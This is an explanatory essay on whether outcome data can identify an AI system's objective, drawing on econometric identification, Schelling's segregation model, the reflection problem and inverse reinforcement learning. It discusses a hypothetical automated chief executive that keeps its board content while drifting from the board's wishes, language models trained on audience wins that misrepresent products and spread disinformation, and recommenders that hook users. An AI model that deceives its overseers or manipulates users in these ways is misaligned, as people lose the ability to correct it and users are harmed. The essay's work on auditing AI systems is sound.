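# Observational Equivalence of AI Objectives: What Market and Social Outcomes Can Reveal About What an AI System Pursues

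## What it means for two AI objectives to be observationally equivalent

Two explanations of what an AI system does are observationally equivalent when they imply the same probabilities for everything an outside observer can record. The idea comes from econometrics, the branch of economics that fits models to data. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, traces it to Philip Wright, who pointed out in 1915 that an apparent demand curve for pig iron, which sloped upward, was really a supply curve mapped out by shifts in demand. Much of what outsiders know about a deployed AI system is data of this sort, such as the prices a pricing program charged, the clips a feed showed and which ones people clicked, or the loans a scoring model refused. Sometimes outsiders can't infer what the system pursues from such records, however long the records are.

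A system's objective is what its choices tend to bring about, written as a payoff or reward function that assigns each result a number. It can differ from the objective the developer states and from the one the developer trained the system on. A misaligned objective gives weight to something that users or the public would not want pursued. Behaviour means the choices themselves, such as which price to charge or which clip to show. Outcome data are the results visible from outside, which also depend on what other people do. A shop's earnings from a price, for example, depend on its rivals' prices and on its customers, all of whom are adjusting to one another. Economists often read market data as coming from an equilibrium, a state in which no participant gains by changing only its own behaviour. On that reading, each number in the data depends on several participants' objectives and on the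 rules they act under.

Suppose a video feed has filled up with angry political clips. The recommender, the program that picks the clips, may have an objective that gives weight to anger. Platforms may be competing so hard for attention that none can offer a calmer feed without losing viewers. Viewers may click more on angry clips. Or the platform's design may be responsible, for instance if the software counts an autoplayed clip as a view after three seconds. The log of clips and clicks could look the same in all four cases.

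### Structures and the data they imply

Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, divided inference from data to behaviour into two steps. The first is to infer the probability distribution that produced the observations, which is a task for ordinary statistics and gets easier with more observations. The second is to infer, from that distribution, the equations that describe how people behave. Sample size has no bearing on this step.

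The second step needs a structural model, which derives outcomes from objectives, constraints and an account of how agents decide. Koopmans used "structure" to mean a complete specification with every numerical value fixed, including the objective and its weights, the users, the rules, and the probabilities of unobserved random disturbances. He used "model" to mean the set of structures the investigator is willing to consider. One can compute the distribution of the data from a structure, but inferring the structure from the distribution is harder because several structures may produce the same distribution.

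Write P(data | S) for the distribution that structure S implies. Structures S and S′ are observationally equivalent if

P(data | S) = P(data | S′)

for all the data that could arise, and under every value of whatever outside conditions (weather, tax rates) the data cover.

A related concept is identification. Under a given model, data of a given kind identify a quantity if all structures in the model that are observationally equivalent to the true one give that quantity the same value. Dufour and Hsiao (2006) define this for any function of a structure's parameters, so an auditor may be able to recover a feature of an objective even when the full objective can't be recovered. In an example from Koopmans, buyers respond to price, this year's income and last year's income. Under his assumptions, the data identify the relative importance of the two incomes but contain no information about how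 strongly buyers react to price. Similarly, someone who only wants to know whether a recommender's weight on anger is above zero doesn't need to identify the full objective. When several values of a quantity are consistent with the data and the model, econometricians call the set of those values the identified set.

More data can separate two structures whose predictions differ slightly, but not two that are observationally equivalent. Suppose that one explanation of the feed implies that viewers click 10.0% of angry clips and another implies 10.1%. A thousand showings won't separate them, but around 360,000 put two standard errors between the two rates, and a large platform collects that many quickly. By Bayes' rule, the odds on S against S′ after seeing the data are the prior odds multiplied by P(data | S) / P(data | S′). For equivalent structures that ratio is 1 whatever the data turn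 out to be, so an auditor who began at 70 to 30 in favour of a misaligned objective will still be at 70 to 30 after a billion rows. This is why, as Lewbel puts it, the study of identification logically precedes estimation. If the data do not identify a quantity, no estimator can be relied on to converge to its true value as the data accumulate.

### Schelling's neighbourhoods

The best-known illustration comes from the economist Thomas Schelling (1971), who asked in *Dynamic Models of Segregation* how much an observer can infer about people's preferences from residential segregation. He worked by hand and told readers they could check his results with a roll of pennies, a roll of nickels and a sheet of paper.

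Counters of two colours sit at random on a board of 13 rows and 16 columns, with about a third of the squares empty. Each counter represents a household, and its neighbourhood is the eight squares around it. A household moves if fewer than half of its neighbours share its colour, and it goes to the nearest empty square where at least half do. Each move can prompt others, and the process continues until it reaches an equilibrium, where no household wants to move. At the start, the two colours had on average 53% and 46% of neighbours like themselves. At the end, the figures were about five-sixths and four-fifths, and the share of households with no neighbour of the other colour had risen from roughly 10% to roughly 40%. No household's rule required this separation, since a chequerboard pattern would have satisfied all of them, if one ignores the empty squares.

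In another run, Schelling gave the households a different motive. Each wanted three neighbours of its own colour and didn't care how many it had of the other. Just over 75% of neighbours ended up alike, and 38% of households had no neighbour of the other colour. Anyone shown the boards from both runs would struggle to tell which households refused to be outnumbered and which only wanted some company.

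Those two runs are similar but not exactly equivalent. Their averages differ by a few points, and with enough boards a statistician could probably tell the motives apart. The article also contains cases of exact equivalence. Suppose that the two groups already live in wholly separate areas. Households that would accept being a 25% minority stay where they are, because the first to move would be alone among the other group. Households that insist on a majority stay too, so mild and strong preferences produce the same map indefinitely. In Schelling's second model, of a single neighbourhood with fixed boundaries, each household has a highest ratio of the other colour to its own that it will tolerate. Schelling first read these limits as a taste for living apart, then noticed that they could equally belong to people who prefer mixed neighbourhoods up to a point. The limits are the same under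 both readings, so the outcomes are too.

Still, the map is some evidence of the households' motives, though it can't single one out. With equal numbers of each colour, households that wanted at least about a third of their neighbours to be like them ended up with fewer than 1.5 like neighbours for every unlike one, while those that wanted at least half ended up with more than four. A heavily segregated map therefore counts against very mild preferences, provided that the households started out mixed and moved by Schelling's rules. Households that also wanted to limit how many neighbours were like them left distinctive clusters of empty squares.

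Schelling's model shows that segregation can arise without anybody wanting it, not how it arose in any actual place. *The Schelling Model* (2012), a notebook page, calls the model extremely beautiful but says it has "absolutely nothing to do with" how racial segregation in America began. Schelling himself left out organised discrimination and the sorting of rich from poor, though he did not claim that they matter less. The possibility he established is enough to show that a segregated map alone does not prove that anybody wanted segregation.

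### Why the cause decides the remedy

Koopmans pointed out that any of the observationally equivalent structures would do if the only aim were to predict next month's data under this month's arrangements. But he added that a policy changes the structure, and that structures fitting all the data recorded so far equally well can then predict different outcomes.

His example is a market with price p and quantity q:

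demand: q + αp + ε = u

supply: q + γp + η = v

Here α is positive (buyers take less at a higher price), γ is negative (sellers offer more), ε and η are constants, and u and v are random shifts that average zero. A prankster who knows the true equations could add two-thirds of the demand equation to one-third of the supply equation and present the result as demand. He could then add two-fifths of the demand equation to three-fifths of the supply equation and present that as supply. Every price and quantity that satisfies the true pair also satisfies the fake pair, and the fake equations have the right form. As long as their price coefficients also have the right signs, no amount of data would expose him.

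Suppose α is 1 and γ is −1. The fake slopes are then 1/3 and −1/5, which have the right signs. If the government taxes sellers by 1 per unit sold, sales fall by 1/2 under the true equations and by 1/8 under the fake ones. The predicted effect of the tax differs by a factor of four, even though both sets of equations fit every past observation equally well.

The remedy for the feed also depends on the cause. If the recommender's objective gives weight to anger, retraining the model to remove that weight addresses the cause. If competition is the cause, the retrained model will lose viewers to rivals that show more anger, and the operator will have a strong reason to undo the change, so the remedy has to be a market rule that binds all of them. If viewers click on anger because the feed contains little else they enjoy, any recommender that aims at clicks will end up promoting it, and the remedy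 is to change what users are offered. If the three-second counter is the cause, the recommender is responding sensibly to a bad measurement, and a newly trained model will do the same until somebody redesigns the counter.

Real cases mix these causes, and Schelling saw a further difficulty. Differences in income might start a degree of segregation, people might then become conscious of colour, and removing the income differences entirely might no longer undo the segregation. A feed could behave the same way, because creators who built their audiences on outrage would still have those audiences after the recommender was retrained. In Schelling's analysis of quotas, capping the number of one group in a neighbourhood produces a stable mixture under some schedules of tolerance, while others require caps on both groups. No cap works where the two groups' tolerances do not overlap. Whether a quota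 succeeds therefore depends on preferences that cannot be determined from the map.

### What can break a tie

Whether two objectives are observationally equivalent depends on the kind of data and the assumptions, and changing either can end the equivalence. Koopmans considered a crop market in which rainfall is measured and affects supply but not demand. Any mixture of the supply and demand equations then contains rainfall, so it can't be mistaken for the demand equation, and the data identify demand. The supply equation remains unidentified until some other variable, such as consumers' income, affects demand but not supply.

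Identification here required both a measurement of rainfall and the assumption that rainfall belongs in only one equation (an exclusion restriction). It fails if rainfall might enter both equations or turns out not to affect supply. Koopmans also examined a dispute over whether economists could identify an investment equation by splitting investment into four categories. The split helped only because some categories had explanatory variables of their own. Similarly, click data broken down by forty topics may be no more useful to an auditor than a single series if all forty series respond to the same things.

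Sometimes an assumption is enough without any new data, which makes assumptions tempting. An investigator who assumes that the shifts u and v are statistically independent can detect the prankster's mixtures, because the fake shifts will generally be correlated. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, recalls a warning that Koopmans and Olav Reiersøl issued in 1950 against choosing assumptions to make the quantity of interest identifiable. Researchers in the programme she surveys start from the data with as few assumptions as possible, then add assumptions and report what each one contributes. Some assumptions are unavoidable. Lewbel notes that even a randomised experiment rests on assumptions about measurement error, who drops out and whether participants influence one another.

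Whether two objectives are observationally equivalent depends just as much on the kind of data available. In Lewbel's example, an experimenter learns what happens only at the temperatures the equipment can reach. Similarly, a deployed system's log covers only the conditions that have arisen. Two objectives may produce the same behavior under all of those conditions but different behavior under others. They may also produce exactly the same clicks but differ inside the model, which someone with access could inspect.

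The auditor therefore starts by writing each rival explanation as a structure that implies probabilities for the same data, then works out on paper which explanations no amount of that data could separate. The next step is to look for a change that affects one part of one explanation and leaves the others alone. If the search fails or only partly succeeds, the auditor reports a range of objectives and the assumptions behind it. If that range still includes objectives that call for different remedies, the auditor stops studying outcomes and examines the system itself.

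## Writing down the rival explanations of one outcome

An auditor can't compare two explanations until each is precise enough to predict data. "The platform's competitors forced it to show bait" is too vague, because nobody could work out from it how much bait the feed will contain next month, or how much it would contain if a competitor closed. Each explanation has to be a structure in Koopmans's sense, with every number filled in.

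Take an imaginary feed-ranking system that sets the share x of its posts that are bait, meaning posts written to get a click whether or not they are worth reading. It picks the x that maximises

(m + k + u)x − x²/2

Here m is the system's own weight on bait, k is the gain from holding on to users who might leave for a rival platform, and u is the users' taste for bait. The last term is a cost. It grows faster than x because the first bait posts push out filler, while later ones push out things people came for. Each small increase in x brings a benefit at the rate m + k + u and a cost at the rate x, so the system stops where the two rates are equal:

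x = m + k + u

(as long as the sum lies between 0 and 1).

Suppose the auditor finds that 60% of posts are bait. The system's own objective might be mostly responsible, with (m, k, u) = (0.4, 0.1, 0.1), or competition might be, with (0.1, 0.4, 0.1). A third possibility is (0, 0, 0.6), where users are simply getting what they like. All three predict a share of 0.6. The actual share will vary from week to week, but if it follows the same distribution in all three cases, the explanations are observationally equivalent.

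Even so, the equation shows how much the effect of retraining depends on which explanation is right. Retraining the system so that m is zero would cut bait to 20% of the feed if m was 0.4, but only to 50% if m was 0.1. The equation also shows what the auditor could learn from new evidence. If a survey established that u is 0.1, the auditor could rule out the explanation that rests on users alone and would know that m + k is 0.5, but not the value of either term. To separate them, the auditor would need something that changes k alone, such as the exit of a rival platform.

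The equation leaves out a fourth term, for a badly built environment such as the three-second view counter. If that term's true value is 0.2, an auditor working with only three terms will attribute the 0.2 to the system, the market or the users.

### The reflection problem

So far k has been a fixed number. In an actual market it would depend on what the other platforms show. Suppose that k = c·x̄, where x̄ is the average bait share in the market and c measures how strongly each platform responds to it. If the platforms are alike, each one ends up at the average, so x = m + u + cx, which rearranges to

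x = (m + u)/(1 − c)

The share is 0.6 when m + u = 0.5 and c = 1/6, and also when m + u = 0.2 and c = 2/3. These are the two earlier explanations, with k at 0.1 and 0.4 respectively. In both cases, every feed in the market is full of bait. Either each platform would have shown most of it anyway, or the platforms are matching one another.

Econometricians call this the reflection problem. Manski (1993), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, asked whether a researcher who sees only how people behave can infer that a group's average behaviour influences its members. Manski (2006), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, explained the analogy behind the name. Someone sees a person and their mirror image move at almost the same moment. The image might be moving the person, the person might be moving the image, or both might be responding to something else. Watching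 more people in front of more mirrors won't help an observer who knows nothing about optics. Similarly, members of a group might do something more because others in the group do it (endogenous effects), or they might behave alike because they are alike or face the same environment (correlated effects).

Manski's linear model, adapted to platforms, shows how the ambiguity arises. Let platform i's bait share be

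xᵢ = c·x̄ + a + b·zᵢ + eᵢ

where zᵢ is something the auditor can measure, say the average age of the audience, b is its effect, and eᵢ is chance, which averages zero. The term a covers whatever the platforms in one market have in common, such as the same advertisers or the same off-the-shelf ranking software. Averaging the equation over the market gives a = (1 − c)x̄ − b·z̄. Substituting that back in leaves

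xᵢ = x̄ + b(zᵢ − z̄) + eᵢ

and c has disappeared. Whatever value of c somebody proposes, there is a value of a that makes it fit. An auditor with perfect records of every platform would learn how audience age affects bait and would learn nothing about whether the platforms imitate each other.

Removing the catch-all term a doesn't fully solve this problem. The working-paper version, Manski (1991), also titled *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, assumes that groups have no hidden features in common and still finds several situations in which the data don't identify c. If all platforms in a market have audiences of the same age, then x = (a + bz)/(1 − c), and moving c from 0 to 1/2 while halving a and b leaves every prediction unchanged. If instead the average age is the same in every market, the influence of the other platforms is a constant, and nobody can tell it apart from a.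 Audience age helps identify c only if it affects bait and varies both within and between markets. Manski says the variable that defines the groups must be "moderately" related to the variables that affect behaviour directly.

The auditor also has to know in advance which platforms compete with which. In Manski's example, a researcher has data on students' ability, ethnicity and achievement. If the researcher assumes that students compare themselves with others of the same ability and ethnicity, the data will always fit the claim that each student's achievement mirrors the group's and that ability has no direct effect. If the researcher assumes instead that they compare themselves with everyone of the same ethnicity, and lets ability and ethnicity affect achievement directly, the data can fit the claim that peers have no influence. The auditor faces the same difficulty, because a short-video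 app may be competing with other short-video apps or with everything else on the phone.

Many economists distrust claims of social influence, while many sociologists treat social influence as fundamental. Manski thought the two groups still disagreed because data on behaviour can't readily distinguish their hypotheses. A dispute in AI safety is similar in some ways.

### Competition without a culprit

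*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes processes that tend to reach the same outcome regardless of which agents carry out which steps. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it doesn't much matter who is in front.

The harmful example is a story called the Production Web. Companies adopt software that can do managers' jobs, and those that don't adopt it fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with each other, too fast for governments or their own boards to follow. Eventually their activity uses up resources that people need to survive. In a second version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In the original story the companies switch to digital currencies, while in a third version banks automate to keep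 up with them. All three versions end the same way. Critch treats competitive pressure as a control loop that keeps pushing the economy towards faster production, so aligning or shutting down one company's system may not be enough to stop it.

Critch explains such an ending in two ways, as the result of many agents' combined behaviour or of competitive pressure that gradually pushed humans out. Critch compares these explanations to chemistry and biology as accounts of the human body. On that reading, both describe the same structure, so no data could favour either, though they suggest different interventions.

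Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, offered a rival explanation in the comments under Critch's post, objecting that the story works only if the systems are failing their owners. A company run by an aligned system would also automate, join the network of trades and produce about as efficiently as possible, so competition explains why the companies produce so much. But it doesn't explain why they would spend the proceeds on things their shareholders don't want, or let the shareholders starve.

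Critch answered by describing how the slide might happen. At first the automated chief executive checks in regularly with the board. The board notices that these meetings make the company slower than its rivals and orders fewer of them, even after the system warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well. Every board would prefer that all boards stop cutting meetings, but they fail to agree to do so. Christiano replied that a system which keeps its owners content from day to day while drifting away from what they want is a clear example of misalignment.

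Critch and Christiano disagree partly about what "aligned" means. Critch treated alignment as a matter of degree, while Christiano asked whether the systems knowingly passed over actions that would have been better for their owners. They could agree about every decision in the story and still disagree about whether to call the chief executive misaligned, so outcome data can't resolve that part of the disagreement.

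Most of the obvious statistics would not distinguish the two explanations, because both predict rapid automation, high output, low prices and heavy trade between machine-run companies. A low payout to shareholders seems more informative but is also ambiguous, because the system's objective may not include its owners' interests, or the system may be reinvesting everything to survive.

Data could settle how large the competitive penalty is. If Critch is right, a company that keeps its board meetings, or spends more on its owners, should fall behind its competitors quickly. Christiano expected the loss to be very slow. He estimated that in an economy that saves 99% of its income, a participant who saves only 95% would see its share fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. (If wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate, the fall is closer to a third, which helps his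 case.) An auditor could compare the growth of companies that keep human checks with that of similar companies that drop them. Competition is a poor explanation if the companies with checks lose almost nothing and the others still withhold resources from their owners, but a good one if the companies with checks are gone in three years. The comparison would need to account for other differences in how well the companies are run, since those that keep the checks may be better or worse run in other ways.

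The penalty could also vary a lot by industry. One reader of Critch's post pointed out that the stories assume much of the economy always makes the most efficient change available, when large firms can survive for a long time while inefficient and customers can push back. In the feed example, this means k may be small even in a market with many rivals.

### When competition changes the model

All this treats competition as something outside the system. But a company that trains its model on whatever wins customers is changing the system itself. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what such training does to language models. (Moloch is the blogger Scott Alexander's name for whatever keeps a system going when everyone in it hates it.)

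The experiment had three contests. In sales, the model wrote a pitch for a product from its Amazon description. In elections, it wrote a campaign statement from a candidate's biography, and on social media, it wrote a post about a news article. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different personas. Each simulated person read two messages, wrote down their thoughts and picked one of the messages.

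El and Zou trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, by two methods. For rejection fine-tuning, they had the model write competing messages, then trained it to produce the one that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning that preceded it. Text feedback added a second task, predicting what the 20 audience members had thought of the messages. They then tested the models in each contest on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles. GPT-4o, a larger model, checked the messages for several kinds of harm, and human evaluators checked GPT-4o's accuracy.

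In their abstract, El and Zou pair a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but the gain comes from rejection fine-tuning and the rise comes from text feedback. For elections they pair Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism. Only the social media figures all come from one model and one method. The table below pairs figures from the same model and method. Each cell gives the percentage of messages that GPT-4o flagged and, in brackets, by how many percentage points the trained model's win rate against its untrained version exceeded 50%.

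| Harm | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 (+0.08) | 1.27 (+0.52) |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 (+6.26) | 2.60 (+5.93) |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 (+2.41) | 7.23 (+3.04) |
| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 (+4.16) | 6.41 (+4.87) |
| Elections: populism | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 (+2.41) | 29.87 (+3.04) |
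| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 (+4.16) | 24.97 (+4.87) |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 (+5.44) | 4.79 (+7.51) |
| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 (+2.82) | 5.53 (+2.43) |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behaviour | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 (+5.44) | 1.86 (+7.51) |
| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 (+2.82) | 1.37 (+2.43) |

Harm usually rose, but often from a low base. The most striking number in the abstract, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, is Qwen's rise from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts, or from about 17 to about 49 posts if each of the 1,024 articles produced one. Llama's social media disinformation fell under both methods, from 7.78% to 6.64% and 5.53%, while its posts became more popular. Qwen's rate of misrepresentation in sales rose by half under rejection fine-tuning, with almost no gain in sales.

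El and Zou also checked one result with human participants, who compared product pitches from Llama before and after training with text feedback. Participants chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), which is close to the simulated result and very unlikely to be chance. This supports the gain in sales but doesn't show that misrepresentation produced it. The table suggests that most of the gain had other causes, since GPT-4o found misrepresentation in only 2.60% of the trained model's pitches. Even if every one of those pitches had turned a certain loss into a certain win, they would account for less than half of the 5.93-point gain.

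The experiment doesn't isolate competition either. During training, the audience compared messages from the same model. A monopolist who showed customers two drafts of an advertisement and kept the more popular one would collect the same data. In terms of the feed example, the training signal mixes k with u. El and Zou can reasonably call it market pressure, because companies with rivals have a strong reason to train this way, but they didn't vary the number of rivals.

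Still, the training changed the models' weights, so a pressure that acted during training became a tendency of the trained models. At test time, each model wrote its message from the product description, biography or article, without seeing a competitor's message. In most cases it produced more misrepresentation or populism, despite explicit instructions to be truthful.

The triples (0.1, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.1, 0.1) could therefore describe the same feed in two different years. Suppose the operator starts with a ranking model that itself gives bait little weight, and manually boosts bait because rivals are taking its users. Later it trains a new model on the results of the boosted feed and removes most of the boost, since the new model promotes bait without it. The share stays at 60% throughout. An auditor who blames competition in the first year is right, and so is one who blames the objective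 in the second, though the objective exists only because of the competition.

Each explanation should therefore be dated and state both what the system was trained on and what it faces now, because the remedy depends on both. In the second year, a rule that ended the rivalry would leave most of the bait in place until somebody retrained the model. The effect of retraining alone might not last while the operator still had rivals.

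## Inferring one system's payoffs and patience from its choices

An auditor can't identify a system's objective from its choices alone, even when the influence of rivals and users is fully accounted for. Suppose that a feed has no rivals, that the auditor knows exactly how each post affects the user, and that the log records every choice and its circumstances. A choice can be valuable to the system immediately or through the situation it leads to, and the log doesn't show how the total value divides between the two.

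### Choices with consequences

*Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2019) describes the standard example in econometrics, the economist John Rust's 1987 study of how Harold Zurcher managed a fleet of buses. In each period, Zurcher could keep running a bus or replace its engine, which cost a fixed amount and reset the mileage to zero. Rust observed the mileages and replacements and wanted to infer the payoffs behind Zurcher's decisions.

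His model is a dynamic discrete choice model, in which an agent repeatedly picks among a few actions and weighs their future consequences. It can also describe a feed that shows one user one post per period. The state, s, is whatever matters for the decision and carries over from one period to the next. Here the user is either calm (C) or hooked (H), meaning that they open the app compulsively. The action, a, is to show a useful post or a bait post. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state s′ given the current state and action. To keep the arithmetic simple, a useful post always leaves the user calm in the next period and a bait post always leaves them hooked.

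The payoff r(s, a) is the part the auditor wants to find. The discount factor β, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the system gives today to a payoff one period later. If β is 0.9, a payoff of 1 two periods from now counts as 0.81.

The model also adds a random shock to each action's payoff in each period. The shocks stand for reasons the system had that the auditor can't see, such as an unusually good useful post that day. Without them, a system with one best action in each state would repeat it every time, and the auditor would learn only which action ranked highest. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that this would reveal very little about the payoffs. Even a constant payoff would fit, since it makes every action optimal.

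Let V(s) be the total payoff the system can expect from state s onwards if it chooses as well as it can. Let Q(s, a) be the total it can expect from taking action a now and choosing as well as it can afterwards, leaving out the current shock. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, links the two:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + βE[V(s′)]

where E means the average over the possible next states. In each period, the system takes the action for which Q plus the shock is largest. Econometricians usually assume that the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, because the formulas then become simple. If the shocks average zero and have the standard spread, the probability of action a in state s is

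p(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, b))

and the value of being in state s is

V(s) = ln Σ exp(Q(s, b))

where both sums run over all the available actions b. This is the logit model. With two actions, only the gap between their Q values affects the probabilities. A gap of 0 means that the system picks each action half the time, a gap of 1 means that it picks the better one 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means 88%. The spread of the shocks sets the unit, so a payoff of 1 is large or small only relative to the reasons the auditor can't see.

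These formulas already assume a good deal about how the system decides. The version that Magnac and Thesmar (2002) analyse in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* assumes that the agent knows the true transition probabilities, which they call quite a strong assumption. It also assumes that the shocks in one period depend on those in the last only through the visible state and action.

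With a long enough log, the auditor can learn the choice probabilities by counting. The share of occasions on which the system showed bait to a calm user approaches p(bait | C), and similar counts give the transition probabilities. Suppose the auditor knows all of these exactly. The auditor must still take Koopmans's second step, which is to infer the structure behind the data from the data's distribution.

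### The same model in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers call the task of inferring a reward function from behaviour inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). "Reward" is their word for payoff. A common version of IRL has no hidden shocks. Instead, the agent chooses a probability q(a) for each action and earns a bonus for being unpredictable. The bonus is the entropy of its choices,

H(q) = −Σ q(a) ln q(a)

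which is zero for an agent that always takes the same action and largest for one that takes all actions equally often. In each state, the agent picks the probabilities that maximise

Σ q(a)Q(s, a) + H(q)

This sum changes with q(a) at the rate Q(s, a) − ln q(a) − 1. At the maximum the rate must be the same for every action, since otherwise the agent could gain by shifting probability between actions. So ln q(a) equals Q(s, a) minus a constant, which makes q(a) proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), as in the logit formula again. Putting these probabilities back into the sum gives ln Σ exp(Q(s, b)), the same value of being in state s as before.

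*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives the full proof. If the shocks average zero and have the standard spread, and the entropy bonus has a weight of one, then the same payoffs and the same β imply the same probabilities for every sequence of states and actions. An auditor therefore can't tell from a log whether a system had hidden reasons for its choices or was randomising on purpose. This is a mild case of observational equivalence, because the auditor would infer the same payoffs either way. The equivalence also means that any identification result in one field holds in the other.

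### Payoffs that leave every choice unchanged

Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and define a new payoff

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + βE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

When the system takes an action that leads to state s′, the extra terms add βΦ(s′) to its current payoff. One period later, in state s′, they subtract Φ(s′). Subtracting Φ(s′) next period lowers today's value by βΦ(s′), so the two cancel. Only the subtraction of Φ(s) for the current state remains, and it is the same whatever the system does now.

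To check this, suppose that the new values are V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s). The Bellman equation then gives

Q′(s, a) = r(s, a) + βE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) + βE[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Q falls by the same amount, Φ(s), for every action in state s, so the gaps between actions and the choice probabilities don't change. ln Σ exp(Q) also falls by Φ(s), which confirms the supposition about V′. Since β is below 1, the Bellman equation has only one solution, so no other values are possible.

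This is potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999 for agents without an entropy bonus. Cao and colleagues proved that, for agents with the bonus, nothing else produces the same effect. In a given environment with a known β, two payoff functions lead to the same choice probabilities only if they differ by a shaping term. Their theorem lets the auditor start from the observed probabilities and any values V(s) at all. The formula

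r(s, a) = ln p(a | s) + V(s) − βE[V(s′)]

then gives the one payoff function that produces both.

With n states and k actions, the payoff function consists of n × k numbers. The choice probabilities in each state must add up to one, so the log supplies only n × (k − 1) independent facts, which is n too few to determine the payoffs. For a feed with 1,000 user states and ten kinds of post, even a perfect log would supply only 9,000 independent facts about 10,000 payoffs. Tracking the user in finer detail adds states, and each new state increases the shortfall by one.

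### Paid for clicks or for hooked users

We can compare two payoff functions in the two-state feed, with β = 0.9. Reward 1 is 1 for a bait post and 0 otherwise. Reward 2 is the result of applying the shaping formula to Reward 1, with Φ(C) = 0 and Φ(H) = −1. For example, Reward 2 for showing bait to a calm user is 1 + 0.9 × (−1) − 0 = 0.1.

| User now | Post | User next | Reward 1 | Reward 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
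| Calm | Useful | Calm | 0 | 0 |
| Calm | Bait | Hooked | 1 | 0.1 |
| Hooked | Useful | Calm | 0 | 1 |
| Hooked | Bait | Hooked | 1 | 1.1 |

Under Reward 1, calm and hooked users are each worth about 13.13 to the system, so the only advantage of bait is its immediate reward of 1. Under Reward 2, a calm user is still worth 13.13, but a hooked user is worth 14.13. Bait brings an immediate reward of only 0.1, but it also produces a hooked user next period, which adds 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 in today's value. The total advantage is again 1. Under both rewards, the system shows bait 73% of the time to calm and hooked users alike, and the two logs follow the same distribution however long they run.

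Yet the objectives look very different. A system with Reward 1 gains from clicks on bait, whatever happens to the user. A system with Reward 2 gains ten times as much from finding the user hooked as from the bait itself, so it uses bait mainly to hook users. Suppose the developer retrains the system so that bait itself earns no reward. Under Reward 1, the share of bait falls from 73% to 50%, the share expected from choosing at random between two kinds of post. Under Reward 2, it falls only to 71%, because the system still gains from hooked users.

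Many other objectives fit as well. For any number h, a system that earns h in each period when the user is hooked, and 1 − 0.9h for each bait post, shows bait 73% of the time. Reward 1 has h = 0 and Reward 2 has h = 1. If h is 1.11, bait earns nothing and the system's only objective is to have hooked users. If h is −1, the system loses 1 whenever the user is hooked but earns 1.9 from each bait post, so it keeps showing bait despite that loss. An auditor can't tell from this log even whether the system's weight on hooked users is above zero.

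The two rewards imply the same behaviour only in this environment, so they are different objectives rather than two descriptions of one. If bait stopped hooking users, for example, they would lead to different choices. Cao and colleagues stress that predicting what an agent will do in a changed environment requires knowing the specific reward it faces, not just some reward that reproduces its past choices.

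### Patience

So far the auditor has known β, but it can't be identified from the log either. Rust showed in 1994 that models of this kind are in general not identified, and Magnac and Thesmar showed that the auditor has to fix β, the distribution of the shocks, and the payoffs of one reference action in every state. In the two-period version they analyse, the auditor also has to fix the reference action's future value. Exactly one set of payoffs for the other actions then fits the observed choices, but if the auditor fixes different values, another set fits equally well.

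Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2026) reach the same total by counting equations in *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. Taking the shock distribution as known, they find that the model has fewer equations than unknowns, with a shortfall of one for each state plus one for β. The two-state feed therefore has eight equations and eleven unknowns.

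The procedure for fitting any β is short. Following Abbring and Daljord, let the reference action pay zero in every state. By the logit formula, V(s) equals the reference action's Q value minus the logarithm of its probability, so

V(s) = βE[V(s′)] − ln p(reference | s)

where s′ is the state that follows the reference action. There is one such equation per state, and together they determine V. The observed probabilities then give the gaps between Q values and therefore every action's Q. Subtracting βE[V(s′)] from each Q leaves the payoff. None of these steps can fail for any β from 0 up to, but not including, 1, so choice data alone can never count against a particular degree of patience.

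In the feed example, a system that earns nothing from bait itself, only from hooked users, will show bait 73% of the time if each hooked period earns it 1/β. That is 1.11 if β is 0.9, 2 if β is 0.5, and 10 if β is 0.1, so a less patient system must earn more from hooked users to make the same choices. A system with β = 0 is unaffected by what it would earn next period, but it will also show bait 73% of the time if it earns 1 for each bait post. Magnac and Thesmar credit Manski with the general result that any dynamic model of this type is observationally equivalent to a static one, in which β is 0.

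People who worry that recommenders manipulate their users are partly worried about patience. A system with β = 0 may do its users a lot of harm, but it never chooses a post for how it will change the user by tomorrow. A system that earns only from hooked users chooses posts almost entirely for that reason. Both systems produce the same log, so the log can't be used to tell whether a system is choosing posts to change its users over time or just to get the next click.

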